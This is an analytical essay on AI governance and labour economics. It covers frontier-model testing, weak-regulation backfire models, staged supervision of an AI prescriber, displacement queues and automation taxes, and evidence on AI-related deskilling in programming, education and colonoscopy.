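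For AI, the closest match is the EU's postponed rules for high-risk uses, which will affect many small companies. The Digital Omnibus already lets firms with fewer than 750 employees and turnover below a set limit file simpler paperwork. The study is a poor guide to the cost of testing frontier models, because a rule for five very large developers cannot deter thousands of small ones, though it could still deter a sixth large developer from joining them. Khan compares such tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to become a frontier developer.

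### Prepare now, restrict later

Winter and Bullock argue that governments can prepare for dangerous AI without slowing it down. Under their strategy of "radical optionality", a government avoids heavy restrictions for now but builds the ability to impose them quickly and competently. They reject the strict form of the precautionary principle, under which a developer must prove that a system is safe before building it, because this rule could do more harm than it prevents.

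They want governments to collect information about frontier models, test them, and protect employees who report dangers. They also want governments to set security standards that keep spies from stealing models, and to hire more technical experts than current rules require. Agencies should be able to update the definition of a frontier model so that a cost threshold does not become obsolete.

Many of these measures are cheap. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. They would support almost unlimited spending on more expensive measures, even on a programme with a 95 percent chance of being useless, because the stakes are so high.

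That argument is convincing about funding but less so about staff. A government that suddenly tripled its testing budget would still be competing with AI companies for the same few specialists. A new agency needs years to train its own, which is a reason to start early.

Winter and Bullock also address the objection that a government with new powers may use them too soon or against its political enemies. They reply that testing and reporting are hard to abuse, and they deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. They published their essay in April 2026, before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. That episode supports their view that an unprepared government may act clumsily, but it undermines their assumption that restrictions can wait until the government has the capacity. An official who controls a secret test and can withdraw a model has considerable power, even if the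 test is harmless.

The strategy also needs a way to decide when governments should move from preparation to restriction. Winter and Bullock mention rules that take effect automatically when a specified event occurs, but do not settle what the event should be. Without such a rule, even a well-informed agency might have to wait for Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023.

Congress could also leave a gap in regulation if it cancels state laws too early. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state rules on frontier safety. Khan warns that if Congress cancels those rules before CAISI has working tests, developers could temporarily face neither state rules nor federal tests. Winter and Bullock also want Congress to settle the federal rule before it cancels the state ones.

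### When weak rules backfire

A weak safety rule can also make AI less safe. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a company that adapts it for a particular use. Both can invest in safety, and customers pay more for a safer product.

In the simplest version of their model, each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the final product and pays the square of the amount it adds. Without regulation, each adds half a unit, for a total of 1. Now suppose the government requires the second company to bring the total to at least 0.9. The developer knows the product will reach 0.9 whatever it does, so it adds nothing and leaves the second company to add all 0.9.

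| Rule | Safety added by the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Second company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Second company must deliver 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Developer must reach 0.6, second company 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In this example, any minimum between 0.75 and 1 for the second company alone makes the product less safe. A minimum above 1 makes the product safer, but the developer does only enough to keep the second company in business. When the law sets suitable minimums for both, the product is safer and both companies earn more. Without these minimums, each invests too little because half of the extra revenue from its efforts goes to the other.

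The result depends on customers paying for safety and on companies obeying the rules. Customers may not pay extra to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people, and the developer might then add little safety even without the law.

By this reasoning, the EU postponed the part of its law that was less dangerous to delay. The duties for developers of general-purpose models already apply, while those for many companies that adapt the models will come later. In a numerical example with three such companies, Laufer and colleagues find that regulating the developer alone makes all three products slightly safer. Exempting developers and regulating only the companies that adapt their models would be riskier.

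### Loosening the rules as evidence comes in

Regulators can also start strictly and relax the rules as a system proves itself. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne medicine without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how the supervision changes:

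- A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
- Up to the 500th patient, a doctor reviews each decision after the AI has made it.
- After that, a doctor checks a sample every week.

Patients benefit from the AI from the start, and doctors spend less time on each case as evidence accumulates. Utah had already been similarly cautious in its choice of tasks, letting another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines before it let any AI issue a new one.

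Testing an AI on a few hundred patients can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If doctors find no serious error in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 500 cases without a serious error, that upper limit falls to about 0.6 percent. An AI that made a serious error with one patient in 1,000 would have a 61 percent chance of making none among the first 500.

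Relaxing supervision of an AI after relatively few cases is acceptable for acne creams, because a mistake usually does limited harm and a doctor can correct it. Regulators would need many more cases before relaxing supervision for a drug that can kill. They would also have to decide what to do when the company updates its AI, since a good record with one version may not apply to the next.

The EU plans something similar on a larger scale. By August 2027, every member state should have at least one regulatory sandbox, where developers can test AI under official supervision. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues think regulators can use these sandboxes to learn how to apply the law before they settle its details.

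Regulators deciding whether to relax the rules for frontier models would have to rely on warning signs, such as models escaping test environments or users bypassing safeguards. Utah can check whether its AI chose the right cream, but no one yet knows how many months without a warning sign would show that a frontier model is safe.

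## How fast can workers change jobs and skills?

Workers replaced by an AI need time to find other work, even after a regulator has judged the AI safe. How long that takes depends on how fast employers adopt the AI, even if the same jobs eventually disappear.

Suppose AI will replace 1,000 bookkeepers in a town whose college can retrain 100 people a year. If employers replace them evenly over ten years, each bookkeeper can start a course soon after losing their job. If employers do it in two years, the average bookkeeper waits four years for a place, the last ones wait eight, and some will give up.

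### How a queue slows everyone down

The economist Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models this problem for a whole economy. People who lose their jobs to AI join a queue, in which they search for work, retrain, earn new licences or move to another town. Let U be the number of people in the queue, Z the largest number that the system can return to work in a year, and ρ the yearly rate at which each person would succeed if the queue were very short. The number who return to work each year is then

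M = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z)).

As the queue grows, M gets closer to Z but never exceeds it. Each person's rate of success, as a share of the normal rate, is

(1 − e^(−x)) / x, where x = ρU/Z.

Here x is the demand on the system divided by its capacity. When demand equals capacity, each person's rate falls to 63 percent of normal. When demand is three times capacity, it falls to 32 percent.

Levy Yeyati takes ρ, which is 1.26 a year, from the records of American training programmes. At that rate, people need nine and a half months on average to return to work when there is no congestion. The next table applies the formula to a hypothetical system that can return at most 126,000 people to work each year.

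| People in the queue | Demand relative to capacity | People returning to work per year | Average time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very few | Close to 0 | Few | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 1 | 80,000 | 15 months |
| 300,000 | 3 | 120,000 | 30 months |

People in the queue can also leave the labour force, for example by retiring early or claiming disability insurance. Leaving becomes more attractive when the queue is longer, or when many retrained people apply for the same jobs at once and wages fall.

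### Fifteen years or four

In the main comparison, AI eventually takes over 35 percent of all work, and a tenth of that shift has already happened. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, rising from 10 to 90 percent of its final level in 14.6 years on the slower path and 4.4 years on the faster one.

On the slower path, job losses peak at 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, and Levy Yeyati sets the system's capacity equal to that peak. On the faster path, they peak at almost 9 percent, more than three times capacity. About 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good on the slower path, compared with 26 percent on the faster one. In a workforce of 100 million, that is about 2.5 million and 8.2 million people, respectively.

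The faster path also brings the benefits of AI forward, which adds the equivalent of about six years at full productivity. Levy Yeyati calculates that for this gain to offset the harm in market output, AI must eventually make workers 12.0 percent more productive than they are at the start. Work lost when people leave the labour force accounts for 8.1 points of this, and time spent in the queue accounts for most of the rest.

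Only 7.2 percent is needed to break even in welfare, because people who stop working gain free time. Levy Yeyati values that time at 58 percent of the lost earnings, based on an experiment with job applicants, so only 42 percent of the 8.1 points counts as a welfare loss.

Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with two cases from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. AI raises productivity over ten years by 4.1 percent in one case and 9.4 percent in the other. The higher case meets the welfare threshold but not the output threshold, and the lower case meets neither. The next table shows how much the thresholds depend on capacity. Its last column gives the cost that one more job loss at the peak of the slower path imposes on others in the queue.

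| Capacity (share of workforce per year) | Gain needed, welfare | Gain needed, output | Cost to others, in years of average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 0.31 |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% | 1.29 |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% | 1.85 |

If capacity is only 0.44 percent, the welfare threshold falls back to 7.6 percent. This isn't good news for workers. With so little capacity, many of them leave even if adoption is slow, so faster adoption adds less harm.

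Passing the test doesn't mean that displaced workers gain, because Levy Yeyati adds up everyone's gains and losses and gives no extra weight to people who lose their jobs.

### A cost that employers don't pay

When demand equals capacity, a person who joins the queue returns to work at 63 percent of the normal rate, but the total rate of return rises by only 37 percent of the normal rate because the others in the queue return more slowly. When demand is three times capacity, the total rises by just 5 percent of the normal rate, so the newcomer's gain is almost entirely offset by losses to others in the queue.

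Levy Yeyati estimates that a job loss at the peak costs others 1.29 years of average earnings, or about $95,000 at the average wage in the model. A job loss five years later costs them 0.46 years, or about $34,000. Discounting explains about a quarter of that fall, and the rest reflects changing conditions, mainly a shorter queue.

Suppose an employer would gain $50,000 by automating a job at the peak instead of five years later, even after compensating its own worker. It will automate at the peak, although this costs other workers $61,000 more than waiting would. This is an argument for charging employers more for layoffs at the peak, as some cities charge drivers more at rush hour. More training places would also help, since doubling training capacity removes about three-quarters of the cost to others.

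### What the model leaves out

Nobody has measured the system's capacity. Levy Yeyati assumes a value for it as a scenario and also chooses the shape of the congestion curve, though another plausible curve gives almost the same welfare threshold. A capacity of 2.6 percent of the US workforce would be about 4.5 million people a year. The main federal programme trained only 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year. Most people find new jobs without the programme, so the true capacity could be anywhere between those numbers, but very little of it consists of training places that the government can quickly add to.

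Only the 26 percent is a result of the model. Levy Yeyati estimated the 8 percent share for the slower path from a January 2024 survey and adjusted the model to match it. The survey covers a single point in time, so it cannot show who will stay out of the labour force permanently.

The amount of automation matters more than either of these problems. If AI automates 25 percent of work instead of 35 percent, the welfare threshold falls to 3.8 percent, and at 45 percent it rises to 9.9 percent. But the productivity gain would presumably change too. If the OECD figures are scaled in proportion to automation, the higher figure passes the welfare test at all three levels and the lower one fails at all three. The result therefore depends mostly on how much productivity AI adds for each job it removes.

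Levy Yeyati also assumes that someone always loses their job when work is automated, but employers may instead move people to other tasks. If they kept about three in ten of the affected workers, the welfare threshold would be roughly 3.8 percent, and even the OECD's lower scenario would narrowly meet it.

On the other hand, nobody in the model loses a second job to AI. At the recent pace of AI progress, someone who spends two years in the queue could train for an occupation that AI can do by the time they finish.

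### Workers who cannot borrow

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) find that there is reason to slow automation even when there are enough training places, because banks won't lend displaced workers much against the higher income they expect once they have found a new occupation.

Suppose automation costs a worker $10,000 this year and brings them $11,000 in higher wages next year. A worker who could borrow at 4 percent interest would accept that trade. One with no savings or credit would have to cut back on food and rent, and might refuse even $15,000 next year. Firms compare present and future income at the market interest rate, so they automate faster than these workers would choose.

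In a model fitted to the American economy since 1980, Beraja and Zorzi find that automation should proceed more slowly, reaching its halfway point after 22 years instead of 16. A tax on investment in automation would slow it to this pace, starting at about 5 percent, rising to 7 percent over a decade and almost disappearing by year 25.

The tax benefits workers in automated occupations as much as a permanent 0.80 percent rise in their spending would. Other workers lose 0.19 percent and people who join the workforce later lose 0.08 percent. The overall gain is 0.20 percent. Beraja and Zorzi argue for a tax without giving any extra weight to equality, which is unusual because economists mostly defend such taxes as a way to share income with some loss of efficiency.

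Instead of taxing automation, a government could pay the affected workers. To help them as much as the tax does, it would need to give the average affected worker about $20,000 in wage supplements. That would cost far more than the United States spends on Trade Adjustment Assistance, its programme for people who lose their jobs to imports. Beraja and Zorzi therefore support slower adoption mainly as a substitute for help that governments are unlikely to provide.

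### Tax the use of AI, or slow its invention?

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) also recommend a temporary tax but find no benefit from inventing technology more slowly. In their model, a machine that can do a worker's job lowers the worker's wage to the cost of the machine.

Suppose a worker earns $100 a day and a machine can do the same work for $80. The wage falls to $80. An 8 percent tax on the machine raises its cost, and therefore the wage, to $86.40. The government collects $6.40 that it can share out. If engineers had improved the machine more slowly, so that it still cost $86.40 to run, the worker would earn the same $86.40, but the extra $6.40 would go toward running a less efficient machine.

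Lehr and Restrepo apply this to the automation of routine jobs, such as clerical and factory work. Only about 2.7 percent of the affected workers moved to other kinds of work each year, so half of them would still be in the declining jobs after 26 years. Their incomes fell by 12 percent between 1985 and 2000. The best policy would have been a tax of 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995, phased out afterwards, and it would have cancelled the workers' losses.

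For AI, this reasoning supports slowing adoption rather than development. A company could keep improving its models while a tax discouraged employers from replacing people with them. Delaying the next model would be a clumsy way to protect workers, especially if employers are not yet making full use of the current one. But the analysis leaves out the risk of catastrophe, so it is not an argument against slowing development for safety.

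Lehr and Restrepo prefer payments targeted at displaced workers to any tax, if a government can identify those workers. Identifying them is hard in practice. They cite an estimate that Trade Adjustment Assistance payments rose by less than one cent for every dollar of income American workers lost to trade. Officials might find it even harder to certify that someone lost a job to AI.

### Waiting for a new generation

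Some transitions are slow because experienced workers hardly move. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) use census data on working-age men to compare the spread of electricity and assembly lines in American factories after 1900 with the spread of computers after 1980.

After 1900, employment in the occupations that gained most from the new technology grew quickly, and older and younger men moved into them to a similar extent. After 1980, wages in computer-intensive occupations rose within two decades. But employment in them grew only after 2000, and young people accounted for all of that growth.

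Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to skills. A craftsman in 1900 could apply much of what he knew to a factory job, but few workers in 1980 had skills that resembled programming. In their model, the welfare lost to a slow transition falls by a third if experienced workers can move to better-paid jobs.

If a career lasts 40 years, new entrants replace only about an eighth of the workforce in five years. New entrants would also need to know in advance which skills to learn, and it is hard to learn to work with an unreleased technology. These limits are a stronger argument for helping experienced workers change occupations than for a general delay in deployment.

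AI could follow either pattern. *Skill Specificity and the Pace of Technological Change* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2025) suggests that people may need few new skills to use language models, so the adjustment would be quick. More advanced systems might require specialised skills, and the transition would then depend on younger workers entering the workforce, as it did with computers. But the paper's historical evidence concerns people moving into growing occupations. An office worker may find a chatbot easy to use and still have to become a nurse or an electrician if the office needs fewer people.

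Older Americans who lose their jobs are less likely to return to work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), 73 percent of workers aged 25 to 54 who had lost long-held jobs between 2023 and 2025 were working again in January 2026, compared with 57 percent of those aged 55 to 64.

### How fast are employers adopting AI?

Published estimates of AI use range from a quarter of businesses to nearly nine in ten, partly because they count different businesses and kinds of use. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three of these estimates. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) breaks down the Census Bureau's figures by firm size.

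| Whom the estimate covers | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All American employers (Census Bureau, autumn 2026) | Used AI in the past two weeks | 25% |
| American firms with at least 250 employees (Census Bureau, autumn 2026) | Used AI in the past two weeks | 41% |
| American customers of Ramp, a payments company (September 2026) | Paid for an AI product that month | 56% |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia (Yotzov and colleagues) | Actively use AI | 69% |
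| Organisations in 97 countries (McKinsey, spring 2026) | Regular use in at least one part of the business | Nearly 90% |

The McKinsey figure comes from 1,719 people, more than a third of whom work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. The Ramp figure covers only the businesses in Ramp's data, although FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes it as covering more than half of all businesses.

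The Census Bureau's survey is the best guide to AI use across the economy, because it covers businesses of every size and repeats the same question every two weeks. The share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early autumn 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the bureau broadened its question that month.

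If AI keeps spreading along an S-shaped curve until every business uses it, that rise implies that adoption will take just under nine years to go from 10 to 90 percent of businesses, which is between Levy Yeyati's two paths. This is a rough estimate from less than a year of data. It also measures how many businesses use AI at all, whereas Levy Yeyati models how much of the work AI has taken over, which probably lags well behind. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives use AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

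### Has AI cost many people their jobs?

In a Census Bureau survey between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7 percent of businesses said AI had not changed their employment over the previous six months, 2.3 percent said it had increased it and 2.0 percent said it had reduced it. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, points out that the answers were much the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. These are percentages of businesses, not jobs, so a large company that cuts thousands of positions counts as much as a small shop that hires an assistant.

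Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues say AI has had no effect on employment over the past three years. But on average they expect it to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three. That is about 0.2 percent a year, less than a tenth of the peak job losses on Levy Yeyati's slower path.

Researchers at Yale checked whether the mix of occupations was changing unusually fast, as would be expected if AI were replacing whole categories of workers. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the mix was broadly stable 33 months after the launch of ChatGPT. A later Yale analysis found that the effects were still modest, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

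Announced layoffs look more worrying. In *Challenger Report*, Blumenfeld (2026) counts 75,321 job cuts announced by American employers in November, 71 percent more than in October. Employers blamed AI for 28 percent of them, or about 21,000, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Many of the employers that blamed AI were insurers and makers of consumer products, whereas earlier AI cuts came mainly from technology companies. But employers announced 41 percent fewer cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and unemployment was 4.1 percent in October.

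Employers cited AI in 116,175 planned job cuts from January to August, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Challenger Report* (2026). At that pace, AI would displace about 0.1 percent of the American workforce in a year. The count relies on employers' stated reasons, and some may cite AI because it sounds better than weak sales. It also varies widely by month, from about 3,500 in August to six times as many in November, and excludes people whom firms never hire, including young people looking for their first job.

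A better sign of congestion would be a fall in the share of displaced workers who find new jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.3 million people who lost long-held jobs between 2023 and 2025 because their workplace closed or moved, they had too little work, or their employer eliminated their position or shift. That was almost 30 percent more than in its previous survey, but the share back at work hardly changed, at 66 percent.

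Their pay is less reassuring. Of those who moved from one full-time job to another, 49 percent earned at least as much as in their old job, down from 62 percent. Levy Yeyati expects a rush of displaced workers to lower pay for people who change jobs, among other effects, but a weaker job market could have caused this drop without AI.

About 1.5 percent of the American workforce loses a job in this way each year, counting shorter-held jobs as well. People displaced by AI will have to share training places and job openings with these workers. Levy Yeyati's model leaves these workers out of the queue, so a given capacity would serve fewer of the people displaced by AI than it does in the model.

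### Reasons not to slow adoption

If businesses adopt AI slowly anyway, governments may not need to slow them down. *From Mainframes to Machine Learning* (Agrawal, Kim and Tambe, 2026) describes the spread of digital technology across firms as slow and uneven, and links this to gaps between the skills firms need and the skills workers have. A shortage of skills can therefore delay layoffs as well as new jobs. This is a strong argument against taxing AI now, when it accounts for few job losses.

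It is less reassuring about the future, because employers need fewer skilled staff to run an AI agent that can finish a long task on its own. A slow average pace of change nationally can also hide severe local damage. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that competition from Chinese imports disrupted the jobs of only 1.6 percent of American workers, but lowered those workers' welfare by 9.5 to 12 percent. A town that depends on call centres could face the faster of Levy Yeyati's paths while the country as a whole follows the slower one.

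When Levy Yeyati lets training capacity grow by 5 percent a year, the welfare threshold falls only from 7.2 to 6.5 percent. On the faster path, job losses peak after about two years, when capacity has grown by 12 percent. Doubling capacity before the transition starts would lower the threshold to 3.4 percent, but governments would have to pay for the extra training places before knowing whether workers would need them.

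More training places help only if the training works and there are jobs for people who finish it. Levy Yeyati cites recent evidence that retraining can help workers in occupations exposed to AI. He also cites a French study in which job-search help for some people made it harder for others to find work. Beraja and Zorzi say such programmes have a mixed record.

Critics of a tax add that governments could not design it to fall on AI that replaces workers and spare AI that helps them. Advisor Perspectives' *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026) calls designing such a policy "all but impossible". The objection is stronger for AI than for industrial robots, because a law firm can use the same AI subscription to help its paralegals this year and replace them next year. A tax on all AI would avoid this problem but would also discourage uses that help workers. Levy Yeyati's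 results suggest charging employers for layoffs instead, although they might then hire fewer people.

Delay also postpones gains for everyone else. If AI raises productivity by 9.4 percent, as in the OECD's higher case, the slower path loses more than half a year's output in total, before discounting. If the gain were twice as large, the faster path would be better for both welfare and output, even if AI eventually took over 45 percent of all work. The country could then afford to compensate the people who left the labour force, but faster adoption would not by itself compensate them.

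## Does early use of AI build or erode human expertise?

People who keep their jobs also have to adjust to AI. If they use it early, they can learn what it does well and where it fails, but they may stop practising the skills they need to notice its mistakes.

### How experts are made

Most experts learned by doing the easier work of their profession. A junior programmer fixes small bugs and a junior lawyer drafts routine contracts, and both learn from what goes wrong. AI can now do much of this work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes AI as a shortcut that lets beginners finish a task without learning much from it. An employer who uses AI this way saves money now, but fewer people get the practice they need to become experts.

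The damage would take years to appear. In a profession with 90,000 experts who each train for 10 years and then work for 30, about 3,000 would retire and 3,000 would qualify every year. If employers hired half as many beginners for five years, the number of experts would stay the same for a decade, then fall by 7,500, or about 8 percent, over the next five years. Employers who noticed the shortage only then would wait another ten years for new recruits to qualify.

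No single employer has much reason to prevent this, because a beginner it trains may leave for a competitor. AI may also improve so much that the profession needs fewer experts. But if it doesn't, there will be too few people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

### Programmers learning with a chatbot

Shen and Tamkin tested how AI help affects learning in an experiment for Anthropic. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Half, chosen at random, could use a chatbot that would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

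The programmers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the others. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. AI saved about two minutes on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some programmers spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot.

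Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Let AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
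| Asked a few questions, then let AI take over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top half of the table averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as programmers without AI, while the 12 in the bottom half averaged 33 percent. So people may be able to use AI without learning less if they use it to understand the work. But the participants chose their own approach, and those who asked for explanations might have scored well anyway.

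Shen and Tamkin's experiment falls well short of proving that AI makes people slower and dumber, though Goedecke noted in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that readers were treating it as proof. Participants took the quiz minutes after the task, and nobody knows whether the gap would still be there a month later. On the other hand, the chatbot used GPT-4o, now an old model, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents, which can do the work without the user having to think of good questions.

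Two other studies suggest that the way people use AI matters. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without help, then with AI available on request, then without it again. They asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, so the help may not be the cause.

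*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had been on teams for elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of these contests, a larger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with better results without AI. The elite programmers probably used AI to practise more, while many others used it to avoid practising. This is a reason to keep some exams and contests free of AI, since examiners can no longer tell from finished work which way a person used it.

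### Chatbots and tutors in the classroom

The best-known classroom trial, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), followed nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey through four maths sessions. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a version of it with instructions from teachers to give hints and withhold the answer. The rest had only their books and notes.

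| Group | Practice score, compared with books only | Exam score without AI, compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127% higher | About the same |

The students with the ordinary chatbot did not realise that they had learned less. The teachers' instructions in the tutoring version prevented nearly all of the harm but did not raise exam scores. Judged by practice scores alone, both chatbots would have looked very successful.

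Students can learn more from a better-designed AI tutor. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 194 Harvard physics students studied one topic in class and another at home with an AI tutor. The typical student learned more than twice as much with the tutor, usually in less time. The classes were a demanding comparison because they used group work and not just lectures. But the course staff had designed the tutor carefully, the trial covered only two lessons, and the students took the tests straight afterwards.

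*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews experiments of this kind and also finds that the effects depend on design. It explains why nobody can say whether AI is harming learning across society. Experiments measure learning, but only in small groups. AI companies' usage records cover far more people, but they only show how people use AI, so they can't be used to measure what those people could do without it.

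### Doctors who get used to help

Experts can also lose skills they already have. Scientific American cites a survey in which 77 percent of American physicians and 70 percent of nurses worried that they would lose their skills by relying too much on AI.

The most widely cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. After that, doctors found an adenoma in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4 percent before it was installed.

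Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI.

| Doctors | What counts as a find | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | An adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
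| 6 experienced, Norway | A growth of at least 5 mm | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced, Norway | A growth of at least 5 mm | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish study is observational, so it cannot show how many adenomas the doctors would have found if AI had never been introduced. At about the same time, in January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have had less time to look for them. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no record of how long each doctor spent looking.

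The middle column adds to the doubt. In randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points on average, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Perhaps they had become so inattentive that the AI only partly made up for it. But different patients or busier days could also have lowered both later rates, with and without AI.

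Most of the fall also came from five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The 14 male doctors' rate fell by 2.9 percentage points, which could be chance. Rates fell most at centres where they had started unusually high, as would happen if those early rates were partly luck. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) therefore classes the result as a signal that needs further testing, which seems right.

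The two studies can both be correct, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may pay less attention while they are used to having help, and recover after it is gone. But the Norwegian study was too small to rule out a modest lasting change. The inexperienced doctors' odds of a find could have been anywhere from 21 percent lower to 34 percent higher than before, and that range isn't adjusted for differences between the patients they saw in each period. The study also had no comparison group that trained without AI, so it can't show whether these doctors would have improved more on their own.

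Training with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained without it. But the study included only six doctors, so individual talent could explain the difference.

### Fewer beginners

None of this helps people who never get a first job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

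This is the pattern to expect if AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than experience. But interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic were cutting back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for this by comparing workers within the same firm, which controls for anything that affects all of a firm's staff equally. But a firm that needs to save money may stop hiring beginners first, with or without AI. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. Its averages cover workers of all ages, so they could hide a small loss among the youngest.

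Students already seem to be reacting to the prospect of AI taking jobs. American undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). The decline is speeding up, since the two-year fall of 18 percent implies a drop of roughly 7 percent the year before. Graduate enrolment fell by 27 percent over the same two years.

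Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so a general fall in student numbers can't be the reason. Fear of AI is a plausible cause, but students would also avoid the field if they saw recent graduates struggling to find work for other reasons. Some students may have moved to related degrees. Graduate programmes depend heavily on foreign students, so visa policy could explain part of their larger drop in enrolment.

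Students who chose another subject over computing this autumn would have graduated as programmers in about 2030. They will have chosen well if AI can do most programming by then. But if companies still need people to check the code, fewer computing graduates will be available, and many of them will have learned with AI doing part of the work.

### When people cannot check fast enough

One software company is already short of people who can check AI's work. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews.

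The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because there were more developers, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with at least one human reviewer fell from 89 percent before the change to 68 percent by April 2026. The share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent, and AI reviewed 84 percent of pull requests.

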